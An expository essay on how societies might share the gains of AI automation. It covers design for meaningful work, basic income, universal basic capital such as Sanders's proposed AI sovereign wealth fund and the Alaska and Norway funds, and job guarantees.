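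Residents differ, so the machine's support should also be adjustable, and residents should be able to choose how much human help they get. A woman recovering from a broken hip may be able to stand if the machine takes only part of her weight, and she could lose that ability if it always lifted her completely. A man who hates strangers touching him may want to use the machine with nobody else in the room. If the machine learns from the movements of skilled carers, the third part of the framework suggests that those carers should be able to correct it and have some say over where the home uses it.

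If the home gave all 16 freed hours back to residents, each would have 24 more minutes of company a day. Hertog, Susskind and colleagues agree in *AI and the Future of Work* (2024) that automating parts of care could make room for more human connection, but they warn that whether it does will depend on what decision-makers want. A home that is losing money could buy the carefully designed robot and still cut two eight-hour shifts. The framework therefore has to cover staffing rules and budgets as well as machines.

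### Citizen science, social media and platform work

In citizen science, members of the public help with research, usually unpaid. Volunteers on Galaxy Zoo, which astronomers launched in 2007, sort pictures of galaxies by shape, and researchers have used their answers to train software to do the same. These volunteers have no wages to lose, so compensation for lost wages makes no sense, but they could lose the chance to discover something. Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, was using the site when she spotted an unusual glowing cloud of gas that now bears her name. Software that served the aims of science could sort the ordinary galaxies, pass the odd ones to people and tell them what became of their finds. If the organisers wanted only free labour, they would keep volunteers sorting pictures until the software had learned enough.

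Social media companies earn most of their money by selling users' attention to advertisers. Walzer would object that the market has taken over friendship and public debate, since a post's effect on advertising revenue can decide whether a user sees a friend's news. Users' posts and attention create the value, and *Human Freedom in the Age of AI* (Santoni De Sio, 2024) devotes a chapter to the exploitation of internet users. Paying users for their data would not change how the feed ranks posts. A designer who cared about friendship would let users choose how to rank posts and would judge the feed by whether users later thought their time on it was well spent.

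Platform work is harder to design for because the people who do it want different things from it. An app could show drivers where a passenger is going before they accept the fare, and let them appeal to a person when they think a penalty is unfair. These changes would limit the company's power over drivers, which matters even to those who don't care about the craft of driving. But a delivery rider who wants quick money between classes may not care what the work is for, and may not want a designer to make it more meaningful.

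### The limits of an income

In the book, Santoni de Sio follows a chapter on "the limits of Universal Basic Income" with one on design. He identifies three main risks to freedom: AI gives employers new ways to control and exploit workers, may weaken people's control of their decisions and their responsibility for them, and may help governments and technology companies steer political debate.

An income helps with the first of these, because people who can afford to leave are harder to exploit, but it does little about the others. A patient with a generous basic income may still have no way to question the software that ranks her treatments, and a voter with one may still read only what a company's algorithm picks for her. Santoni De Sio therefore wants AI systems that strengthen workers' freedom, human control and democratic participation.

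This is a good argument that an income is not enough for freedom. Few supporters of basic income would disagree, since even Van Parijs's real freedom requires secure rights as well as money. The argument gives weaker support for putting design first. A cleaner who can't pay her rent might reasonably choose $600 a month over a vote on her employer's software, and the book's three risks don't show that she would be wrong.

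### Who decides what a practice is for?

Walzer answers that the members of a society decide, through the meanings they share. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1983 that Americans argue about medical care because they don't share a view of it. Some think everyone who is sick has a claim to treatment, and others think people should be free to buy more of it, as they buy better houses. Walzer can reply that even a divided society usually agrees on something. Hardly anyone in the United States defends auctioning intensive-care beds, for example, but that agreement doesn't help a designer decide whether a robot should lift residents alone.

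AI also changes practices while people are still arguing about them. Pozzi and van den Hoven (2023), in *Physicians' Professional Role in Clinical Care*, argue that it changes doctors' role and their dealings with patients. If software makes most diagnoses, a doctor may become mainly someone who explains and comforts. Whether that is a loss depends on what medicine is for. Doctors' current habits can't settle that question, because the software is changing those habits.

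Value sensitive design, a method for building moral values into technology, begins with what the people affected consider important in life. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* applies the method to care robots for elderly people, and reports that the method's founders ground these values in human well-being, justice and dignity. Most people would accept those, but they are too general to help designers choose between two robots. One resident may find it undignified to be lifted by a machine, and another may feel the same about being lifted by a young stranger.

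Santoni de Sio and colleagues rely on deliberation instead. Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* propose something similar inside companies, with workers taking part from the start of a system's development. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's podcast *Reimagining the future of work* (2026), the legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl and the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras discuss a "right to shape AI". A right would be stronger than an invitation, because a company that only invites workers' views can ignore them. In 1976 union representatives at Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer facing job cuts, drew up a plan with about 150 ideas for socially useful products, including medical equipment and heat pumps, but management rejected it.

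Even with such a right, someone would have to decide who takes part. A committee of dispatchers would probably decide to keep dispatchers. Drivers who never got the good Friday runs might prefer software that assigns runs without favouritism, and shops might want cheaper deliveries. Ruggiu (2019) adds in *Inescapable Frameworks* that people still disagree about what responsible innovation means, so governments can pursue quite different policies under the same name. Deliberation is still better than leaving the decision to the buyer alone, because it brings out effects that don't fall on the buyer, such as a bruise that nobody notices.

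### Does it favour some ways of life over others?

If the deliberation goes well and most people conclude that good delivery work includes choosing your own route, should the state make every app allow it? Many liberals think the state should be neutral between ways of life, a principle Van Parijs and Vanderborght use to argue against paying people to work. In *Can Political Liberals Have a Coherent Position on AI and Work?*, Place (2025) uses it to challenge common criticisms of AI at work. He follows Rawls's later theory, political liberalism, under which the state may use its power only for reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever they think a good life is.

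Many critics argue that work directed by algorithms is bad because the workers lack autonomy. Place thinks this argument depends on an idea of autonomy that some of those workers don't share. In interviews he cites, one bicycle courier agreed that the technical side of the job was dull but loved the traffic, the neighbourhoods and the people he met. The researcher called such feelings of autonomy an illusion. Place replies that this only ranks the researcher's idea of autonomy above the courier's. He makes a similar argument about alienation, the feeling of being cut off from one's work, since some people would rather do simple work that leaves them energy for other things.

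The objection also applies to Santoni de Sio and colleagues, though Place is not writing about them, because a society that protects the virtues of nursing or driving seems to be telling people how to live. Santoni de Sio is aware of the difficulty, and in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2024), a survey of seven ethical issues, he asks how to define meaningful work in a pluralistic society.

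Part of the answer is that a capability is an option that people may decline. The philosopher Alessandra Buccella calls this the "opting-out" aspect of capabilities and thinks it matters as much as using them. An app could let one courier plan her own route and another follow the arrow on the screen, and neither could fairly complain that the state had chosen her way of life.

A warehouse, however, can't have a different conveyor belt for every worker. Somebody must choose one layout, and if the state stays out, the owner will choose, usually with costs in mind. Leaving the decision to owners is therefore no more neutral in its results than regulating it. Place could answer that he defines neutrality by the state's reasons, not by the results. The question is then whether the state can find a neutral reason to intervene.

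Place believes it can. Rawls thought everyone has an interest in two "moral powers": the ability to form, pursue and revise an idea of the good life, and a sense of justice. Work takes up so much of life that people who can find only jobs with no say, or no contact with others, will struggle to develop these powers. So Place would have the state guarantee a range of choices without prescribing any kind of job. He recommends a strong social minimum, probably a basic income. Workers would also have a legal right to a voice and to contest algorithmic decisions, though they could choose not to use it. He would also support workers who want to own their firm together.

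This also answers the worry that the courier is happy only because he has nothing better to compare his job with, like the prisoner who came to love her cell. Place requires a genuine choice, and a courier has one if he has an income and other offers, but those offers have to exist. If apps that plan every turn are cheaper to run, they may drive out firms that let riders decide, leaving couriers with fewer choices even though nobody voted for that. Place would then have to accept some regulation of the apps, which brings him close to Santoni de Sio and colleagues.

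The duty could fall on employers instead of the state. *Employers have a duty of beneficence to design for meaningful work* identifies five dimensions of meaningful work: purpose, social relationships, skills and self-development, autonomy, and self-esteem and recognition. It bases the duty on Kantian, consequentialist and virtue ethics, so that people who disagree about moral theory can still accept it. Neutrality is a stricter requirement for states than for companies, so placing the duty on employers avoids much of Place's objection. But it does less for workers, because an employer who ignores the duty may undercut one who respects it.

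Other philosophers would give up neutrality. *Work, Play, Reality*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI, presents achievement as part of human flourishing, and defines it as the valuable use of our powers to meet difficult challenges for a worthwhile end. It also holds that the self-esteem people get from achievement helps to sustain democracy. The claim about democracy could appeal even to neutral liberals, if the evidence supported it. But the claim about flourishing would not persuade the courier who has no interest in achievement at work, and he would still have to live with the rules that followed from it.

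### What is left under full automation

The framework is most useful under partial automation, when designers can still decide which part of the work people do. Under full automation, the question of how to arrange jobs largely disappears. In *Productive justice in the 'post-work future'*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns (2024) accept for the sake of argument that technological unemployment becomes widespread and ask how a society should then share the benefits and burdens of work.

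Walzer's part of the framework would still apply. After near-full automation in the toy economy, the richer household could outbid the poorer one for every hospital bed and every place at a good school. Rules that keep money out of those spheres would matter more as incomes grew apart.

Practices that people value for their own sake could survive too. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and people still play, teach and watch chess. Families might likewise prefer human carers even if robots were just as good, and a town could decide to keep them. Most chess players don't live on their winnings, but the carers would need an income. Better-designed jobs can't provide one when wages have fallen to almost nothing, so the town would still need a way to share the income from capital.

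The argument from mental capacities would also change. At first, much of AI's value would still come from what people had written, drawn and decided. As machines learned more from their own work, living people would have contributed a smaller share of that value, and their claim would begin to look like that of the newcomers on White's island.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues could reply that full automation would result from many design decisions, and that a society able to judge them in time might refuse some. The freight company could keep its dispatcher and let the software advise her. A competitor that replaced its dispatchers would have lower costs, so the choice would last only if the law required both companies to keep dispatchers, if customers paid extra for her judgement, or if she and the software together did the job better than the software alone.

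## Giving everyone a share of the capital

A town that keeps human carers after full automation has to pay them out of what the machines earn. It could tax the machines' owners every year and hand out the money, or it could make the carers part-owners who receive a share of the profits directly. Supporters of shared ownership want property to be widely held from the start, so that less income would need to be redistributed later.

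### Why Rawls wanted more than a welfare state

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade worried about automation. He pictured a "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise" in which a few very rich people owned factories that needed hardly any workers, while everyone else competed for jobs as their butlers, footmen and kitchen maids.

Meade didn't think strong unions could prevent this, because employers who had to pay high wages would hire fewer people. A welfare state could tax the rich to support the poor, but high tax rates would discourage work and saving. He preferred a property-owning democracy, a phrase British Conservatives had used since the 1920s, in which most families would own a useful amount of property. Wages could then fall, without making anyone poor, to whatever level kept people employed. To bring this about, he wanted to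 tax gifts and inheritances according to how much the recipient already had, which would give rich people a reason to spread their money among many heirs.

Rawls took the idea of a property-owning democracy from Meade. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he contrasts it with welfare-state capitalism, under which a small class owns almost all the productive assets and the state supports anyone who falls below a minimum. Even a generous minimum would leave the owners able to buy political influence, so poorer citizens' equal political rights would be worth less. Rawls also feared that people who lived on payments for years would feel left out and stop taking part in public life. He wanted citizens to have assets and skills from the beginning, so they could deal with each other as equals.

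The dispatcher who gets her old wage from the state lives under something like the system Rawls disliked. If she owned shares in the freight company, it would owe her part of its profits, as it does its other owners, but she would still have nothing to do all day. Rawls expected most people to go on working, and he counted their training as a large part of what they would own. Full automation would make that training nearly worthless in the market, so people would have to rely on their shares alone.

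Widespread ownership doesn't last by itself. Some people save and others spend, and after a generation or two a few families own most things again. Rawls's state would have to keep taxing inheritances, so it would redistribute too, mainly when wealth passes between generations rather than every month.

### From a cash grant to universal basic capital

In *The Stakeholder Society* (1999), Yale law professors Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed spreading property by giving every American who had finished high school $80,000 in early adulthood, roughly the price of four years at a private college. A 2% annual tax on larger fortunes would fund the grants at first, and recipients who died with enough money would repay theirs from their estates. Recipients could spend the money without supervision. Ackerman and Alstott accept that some would waste it, because they think free adults must be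 able to make mistakes with their own stake.

People could also spend their money carefully and still end up with nothing. The dispatcher might have spent her $80,000 on a degree in logistics, which would have looked sensible until the software arrived.

Governments have tried smaller grants that children can't spend until they turn 18. Britain gave babies vouchers, typically worth £250, until a new government ended the scheme. A US tax law of 2025 puts $1,000 into shares for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If the shares earn 5% a year above inflation, the child will have about $2,400 at 18, which would replace little of a worker's wages.

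The American economist John Roemer designed a system in which nobody could spend the stake. In *A Future for Socialism* (1994), the state gives every adult the same number of coupons at 21. People use the coupons to buy shares, mostly through mutual funds, and can swap one company's shares for another's, but nobody can buy or sell shares for money. Shareholders receive dividends for life, and when they die their shares go back to the state, which gives coupons to the next 21-year-olds. Companies still compete, and the coupon price of a badly run company's shares still falls.

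Roemer also expected his system to reduce pollution. Someone who owns a large part of a dirty factory may gain far more from its profits than she loses from its smoke. An ordinary shareholder under his system would gain only a few dollars while being exposed to the same smoke.

Growiec and colleagues liken Roemer's coupons to current schemes for universal basic capital (UBC). Of the proposals they describe, Korinek and Lockwood's would spread shares in AI companies widely, which would also insure people against uncertainty about how AI will develop. Garman's would have large firms transfer part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone.

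### Two routes to the same income

After near-full automation in the two-household economy, capital earns 285, of which the poorer household gets 28.5 and the richer one 256.5. Suppose the state taxes capital income at 30% and splits the 85.5 it raises equally between the two households.

| | Poorer household | Richer household |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Capital income after the tax | 19.95 | 179.55 |
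| Equal payment | 42.75 | 42.75 |
| Total income | 70.2 | 229.8 |

Suppose the state instead takes 30% of all the capital and gives half of that stake to each household. The poorer household keeps 7% of the capital from its old holdings and gains 15%, for a total of 22%. The richer one keeps 63% and gains 15%, for a total of 78%. Their capital incomes are 62.7 and 222.3, and adding wages brings their total incomes to 70.2 and 229.8 again.

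The match holds only if nobody changes their behaviour. Growiec and colleagues also find that the two policies lead to similar incomes, but they suspect that a tax gives owners worse incentives. Owners can hide profits or move them abroad, and they have a reason to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits.

Growiec and colleagues also argue that a stake grows with the economy automatically, whereas a government has to index a cash payment. Whether a stake does so depends on who owns the new capital. Suppose the richer household saves enough to double the number of machines, and capital income doubles to 570. A 30% tax would now pay each household 85.5, but the original stake would still pay 42.75, because it gives no claim on the new machines. To keep up, the public would need a share of each new investment, which is a lot like a tax.

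A capital stake has stronger legal protection than a government benefit. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court held that workers have no accrued property right to Social Security benefits, so Congress can change them. Shares in a person's own name are her property, and the government can't take them without compensation. Neither protection is certain to last once the economy no longer needs most people's labour. In the model behind *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a government's solvency also depends on adequate taxation, whoever owns the capital.

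### How much control people would get

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that produces their income. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that comes with full robotics. Charity from the machines' owners gives people no control. A UBI gives them a little, because they can vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, adds a shareholder's votes and a claim on dividends wherever a company moves. UBC gives those rights directly to individuals. Beyond that, they imagine UBC with "kill switches", which would let each citizen shut down or destroy a particular piece of equipment.

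Kill switches would replace the power to strike by letting a citizen turn off her rack of servers, much as the dispatcher could once have stopped answering the phone. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and carries immense risks, but they use it to show what complete control would involve. If a million people had switches, some would press them by mistake, and criminals would threaten others into pressing them.

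Trammell and Ho also note that a democratically run fund that votes a large block of shares might influence companies more than millions of separate shareholders would. In the two-household economy, the poorer household has only 22% of the votes after the 30% transfer, so the richer one still decides everything. If a public fund kept the whole 30%, the richer household would still outvote it with 63%. With half the shares, the fund could block any decision that needed a majority.

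### Why people couldn't sell their stakes

A government that wants people to own capital could pay them cash and let them buy it. Trammell and Ho take this option seriously, since some people would rather buy something else, but they give three reasons why a state might hand over capital instead. People who are used to living on wages may save too little. Concentrated ownership may let a few people dominate the rest, so one person's shares help protect other people too. A large fund can also invest more cheaply and buy stakes in private companies that small investors can't.

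*Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025) proposes that households save more, with the help of targeted financial tools. Nobody would have to give up shares, but a family that spends its whole wage on rent and food has nothing to save.

Even a free stake does little good if people soon sell it. Suppose the poorer household sells its new 15% to the richer one and spends the money. Its yearly income is then 27.45, below the 36 it had before the transfer, because the state took part of its old holdings to create the stake. The richer household now owns 93% of the capital instead of 90%. Growiec and colleagues conclude that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate their holdings, or the effect on inequality would collapse.

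Russia tried a version without such limits. In 1992 the government began giving citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply while inflation was destroying their savings, and a small group of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry.

Under a ban on sales, however, someone who needed $30,000 for an operation, or for a van to start a delivery business, might own shares worth more than that and be unable to use them. Lenders would offer cash in return for future dividends, so the law would have to ban that as well. Trammell and Ho note that the government might also restrict borrowing against a UBI, as American law already does for Social Security. If people could not sell their shares or borrow against their dividends or UBI, a stake would feel much like a monthly payment. The main remaining differences would be the shareholder's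 vote and stronger legal claim.

### The Sanders bill

In June 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. He justifies the bill by arguing that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. It would tax companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and only that part would pay the tax. The split would be hard for a company such as Google, whose search engine runs on AI.

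Each company would pay in stock. One with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. A retirement account with $10,000 in the company would be left with about $5,000. Whenever the company issued more stock, including to its employees, it would have to issue a matching amount to the fund, so the new shares wouldn't reduce the public's half. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points out that the bill would override the board and shareholder votes that companies normally need before they issue stock.

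Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, and no more than four could belong to the same party. They would vote the public's shares and put directors on each company's board. The directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when those goals conflicted with the company's financial interests. Because the fund would have exactly half the votes, it could block a merger but not force one through.

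In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office bases its estimate of the fund's worth on June 2026 valuations and expects a 5% annual dividend to pay more than $1,000 a person. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million people. If share prices fell by a quarter, the dividend would drop to about $770. Prices would probably fall if the bill passed, because investors would pay less for companies whose directors could put other goals before profit.

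Sanders's office adds that if the companies lost value, they, not the federal government, would bear the losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the public would still lose half of any value that disappeared, and people who had come to rely on the payment would feel the loss.

The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, on direct payments and on goods such as health care and housing, but Congress would still have to vote for the money, so no payment is guaranteed. The payout couldn't come from selling shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends, although he acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable. If the companies paid dividends worth 1% of their value each year, each person would get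 about $200. The commission could press for larger dividends, but then the companies would have less to invest.

Roll Call judged in June that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. But President Trump likes the general idea, and companies and other politicians have their own versions.

### Smaller stakes and older funds

| | What the public owns or would own | What people get or would get |
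|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half of each large AI company, with votes | Perhaps $1,000 a year each, if Congress agrees |
| OpenAI's plan | 5% of each leading US AI developer | Dividends on Alaska's model |
| Trump administration | Stakes of unknown size | Undecided |
| Governor Newsom's plan | A major stake in the AI economy | Support for displaced workers |
| Alaska's fund | A range of investments bought with oil money | $1,000 each in 2025 |
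| Norway's fund | Small stakes in many foreign companies | Public services |

Trump said in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that no legal mechanism existed for doing this. According to Tom's Hardware, Vice President JD Vance said that Trump prefers equity to cash payouts. The administration has already taken 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel by converting federal grants into shares. Intel's share price has since risen nearly 400%, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). However, the government owns the shares, and the deal gave citizens no dividend.

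In July, news outlets reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. The Decoder reports that the plan calls for every leading US developer to put 5% of its shares into a common fund, and that it may need an act of Congress. OpenAI's part would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $6, and even if several competitors of the same size joined, the annual payment wouldn't cover a week's groceries.

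Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt. Anthropic has proposed capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in May that tells state agencies to explore UBC and worker ownership, among many other things. The announcement from his office, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), mentions severance and employment insurance, but no public fund or dividend for citizens. In June he called for a national fund whose revenue would help workers displaced by automation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Gavin Newsom Proposes AI Equity Fund with Only a Few Details* (2026). The dispatcher could expect more from this fund than from a dividend paid equally to everyone at the same total cost, but officials would have to decide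 whether she had lost her job because of AI.

The idea kept spreading. In August the British MP Liam Byrne proposed a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026). In Texas, Senate nominee James Talarico promised citizens a share of AI companies' profits (Knight, 2026).

Alaska has run a fund like this for 50 years. It invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. According to the findings in Sanders's bill, the dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2022 payment included one-off help with energy costs, but a family of four still couldn't have planned its budget around payments that varied this much.

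Norway's fund also grew out of oil, but its government spends the returns on public services instead of sending people cheques. A guideline limits withdrawals to about 3% of the fund's value a year, roughly its expected return after inflation. The fund invests only abroad, in thousands of companies, and can't own more than 10% of the voting shares of any company except property companies. Both governments controlled their oil before they started their funds. Sanders would have to take the shares from their present owners, who would probably argue in court that the tax was a seizure of property without compensation.

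### A regulator that owns the companies

Abdullahi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* that a government stake raises questions about regulatory conflicts. When OpenAI's offer became public, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. The public would have a conflict too. Suppose regulators wanted to delay a dangerous model and the delay would cut the value of Sanders's fund by 10%. Each American would lose about $100 a year, and some would tell their senators to allow the model's release.

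Supporters can point out that any government that taxes profits already gains when companies do well. But taxes draw on the whole economy, so a setback for one AI company barely affects the budget, while it would matter a lot to a fund that owned only AI companies. Norway mostly avoids this conflict of interest because its government doesn't regulate the foreign companies its fund owns.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, worries that the government would have a reason to make sure AI companies never failed. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund to rescue one. Congress could still rescue one with other money, and it would be under great pressure to do so if every voter's dividend were at risk.

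### Concentrated risk and companies that leave

Sanders's fund would hold only shares in AI companies and couldn't sell them. A financial adviser would suggest the opposite for someone's only savings, but a good argument for this design is that the stake would work like insurance, paying most when people lose most. If AI takes most jobs, AI companies will probably be worth a great deal, and people will need the dividends. If AI does less than expected, the dividends will shrink, but people will still have wages.

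Owning shares could fail to insure citizens against losing their jobs to AI if the companies they owned didn't profit from it. In Growiec and colleagues' model, chips and robots eventually earn far more than AI software, so OpenAI's plan, which covers only AI developers, might leave citizens without shares in the companies that earn the most. Sanders's bill includes hardware and robotics, and a fund that owned part of every large company would be safer still.

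Companies could also move abroad. Trammell and Ho point out that a shareholder's claim, unlike a tax, follows a company wherever it goes. Sanders's bill would also treat an AI company that moved its headquarters abroad as American for tax purposes if its former shareholders still owned more than half of it, unless it did substantial business in its new country. But that rule can't cover a company founded abroad. The bill's threshold is another problem, because a company with $199 million in AI revenue would owe nothing and one with $201 million would owe half its stock. Garman's version is harder to escape, because a company's contribution depends on its sales inside the country, wherever it is based.

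### Do small shareholders control anything?

If each of 260 million American adults had one equal vote in an AI company, no single vote would decide anything, and few people would read the documents before voting. Unlike ordinary shareholders, people with locked stakes couldn't sell if they disliked the company. They would legally own shares, but a few large investors would make the decisions.

Roemer would let people choose among mutual funds, which would have the size and staff to watch companies. A citizen who cared about safety could move her coupons to a fund that voted for it. Sanders would give this job to his commission instead. Citizens would influence the commission only through the president and Congress, but it would have enough votes to block a company's decisions.

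Alaska's experience suggests that people can defend a common fund without voting as shareholders. In a 1999 advisory referendum, 83% of voters opposed spending part of the fund's earnings on the state budget. But in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the next year the state's Supreme Court upheld the cut, ruling that the dividend, like other state spending, depended on a yearly budget decision.

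## Guaranteeing and supporting paid work

Alaska's dividend goes to every resident, whether or not anyone needs their work. If it were large enough, the freight company's dispatcher could live on it, but drivers would no longer rely on her to tell them which bridge was closed. Some philosophers consider that loss a matter of justice, because they think a fair society gives people a chance to contribute as well as an income. If they are right, governments have a reason to keep people in paid work by offering jobs, subsidising wages or sharing out working hours.

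### What a job supplies besides pay

The philosophers Gheaus and Herzog name four goods of work in *The goods of work (other than money!)*. Excellence is getting good at something difficult. Social contribution is doing something useful for other people. Community is doing things with people who treat each other more or less as equals, and recognition is being respected for what one does. A job can supply some of these without the others. A gravedigger may know that her work matters but have no colleagues and get no thanks. Before the 2008 crash, some bankers had skill, colleagues and status, but their work did the rest of society no good.

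Gheaus and Herzog treat these goods as a matter of justice because most people want at least some of them, money can't buy them, and a full-time job leaves little time to find them elsewhere. For example, a pay rise doesn't give colleagues to a man who packs boxes alone all day.

Defenders of free markets, such as the political philosopher John Tomasi, think people can already choose the mix of pay and other rewards they like, for instance by taking lower pay for more interesting work. An engineer may well have that choice, but Gheaus and Herzog reply that the worst-paid jobs are often also the dullest, and that someone with children, a mortgage and few qualifications can't easily move to a better one. Good jobs may also be scarce because customers don't buy enough of what people in those jobs produce.

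The American philosopher Paul Gomberg goes further in *How to Make Opportunity Equal* (2007). He calls his view contributive justice because it concerns what people have the chance to contribute. Suppose ten people run a clinic that needs 400 hours of work a week, 240 of them routine and 160 complex. Six people clean and file full time, and four diagnose and plan. Equal opportunity would give everyone a fair chance at the four good jobs, but six people would still end up without one. Gomberg would share the routine work, so that all ten people did 24 hours of it and spent the other 16 on complex work that developed their abilities.

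Training ten people to diagnose costs more than training four, and some of the ten will never be good at it. AI could make Gomberg's plan easier or pointless, depending on which work it takes over. If AI did the cleaning and filing, the ten could share 160 hours of interesting work. If it did the diagnosing, they would have only drudgery to share, which would be fair but wouldn't give anyone the chance Gomberg cares about.

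### Jobs or activity in general

These arguments are about work, which people can do without an employer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor* distinguishes work in general from employment, in which someone sells labour to an employer, who stands between the worker and the people who use the result. A grandmother who looks after her grandchildren without pay is working.

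So the goods of work are a reason to support paid jobs in particular only if most people can't get these goods any other way. Gheaus and Herzog accept this. They think shorter hours would weaken the case for distributing the goods through paid jobs, and a basic income would weaken it more. If governments found it too hard to distribute the goods this way, Gheaus and Herzog would even count the goods of work as a reason for a basic income.

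The dispatcher's case therefore depends on what she could do with free time and money. A choir could give her excellence and community, and volunteering could let her contribute. Recognition is harder to replace, because it depends on what her neighbours respect, and in 2026 they still ask what she does for a living. Studies of joblessness, beginning with one of the Austrian village of Marienthal in the 1930s, suggest that many people don't find substitutes for what work gave them, although the people studied had usually lost their income too.

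### How a job guarantee works

Under a job guarantee, the government offers a paid job to anyone who asks for one. The American economist Hyman Minsky wanted the state to act as "employer of last resort" at a fixed wage. In a slump, the programme would grow as it hired people whom firms had laid off, and their wages would let them keep spending. When private employers started hiring again, they would offer slightly more than the fixed wage, and the programme would shrink as workers left.

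A right to a job means little if officials can say that none is available. India's rural employment law of 2005 promised each rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year, and an unemployment allowance if it did not get work within 15 days of asking. State governments had to pay the allowance, which gave them a reason to find the work.

Representative Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee on 17 September 2026. Under the resolution, which her office describes in *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026), every adult who wanted a job would have an enforceable legal right to one. The federal government would fund the jobs, and local programmes would run them in partnership with communities. The work would include caring for children and older people, building and maintaining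 public transport, and protecting the environment. Workers would get health care, safe conditions and union rights. They would earn at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026).

The 2024 version also called for non-discretionary funding, The Root reported, so that Congress could not easily cut it in a yearly budget fight. Alaska's dividend lacks that protection, and the state has cut it in its yearly budgets. But a House resolution of this kind has no legal force, so even if it passed, Congress would have to pass a law before anyone could claim a job.

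A wage of $25 an hour would have large effects outside the programme. It comes to $52,000 a year for a full-time worker, roughly what the typical American employee earns. A shop that pays $18 would have to raise its wages or lose its staff. Pressley's office wants that pressure on low-wage employers. The pressure also gives the shop a stronger reason to install self-checkout machines, and the cashiers it no longer needed would then move into guaranteed jobs. A lower wage would draw fewer people into the programme but do less for those with bad jobs.

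Another difficulty is that some tasks need steady staffing, while guarantee workers leave when private hiring picks up. If they staffed a nursery, they would leave for better-paid jobs just as more parents went back to work and needed child care. Planting trees and painting schools can wait for the next slump, but much of the work on Pressley's list can't. A town that wants a reliable nursery has to hire permanent staff, and then the programme no longer shrinks in good times.

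But if AI removed jobs for good, private employers wouldn't hire the workers back, and the nursery could keep its staff for years. The guarantee would become a large, permanent public employment program. Five million full-time workers at $25 an hour would cost $260 billion a year in wages alone.

The net cost would be lower because the public would benefit from the work. If the dispatcher earned $52,000 for work worth $30,000 to her town, the net cost of employing her would be $22,000. If her work were worth nothing, the town could just as well give her the money without requiring her to work.

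Other members of Congress have proposed narrower versions. Senator Cory Booker and Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman would test a job guarantee in up to 15 places with high unemployment, according to the Office of Cory Booker's *Booker, Watson Coleman Reintroduce Legislation to Establish a Pilot* (2026). Local and tribal governments would compete for grants and offer jobs to residents aged 18 and over, with up to eight weeks of paid training, according to PolicyRisk's *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026*. The governments couldn't use these workers to displace existing staff. If AI caused mass unemployment, Representative Greg Casar would fund jobs in housing, infrastructure and care by taxing AI tokens, the small units of text that models process, Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

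### A guarantee paid for by AI

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, propose using AI's productivity gains to fund a job guarantee. They are post-growth economists, who think rich countries should pursue well-being within environmental limits rather than GDP growth. They worry that a basic income would give people financial security but leave a "meaning vacuum". A job guarantee could pay people to do work that markets undervalue, such as mental health support, education and restoring damaged land.

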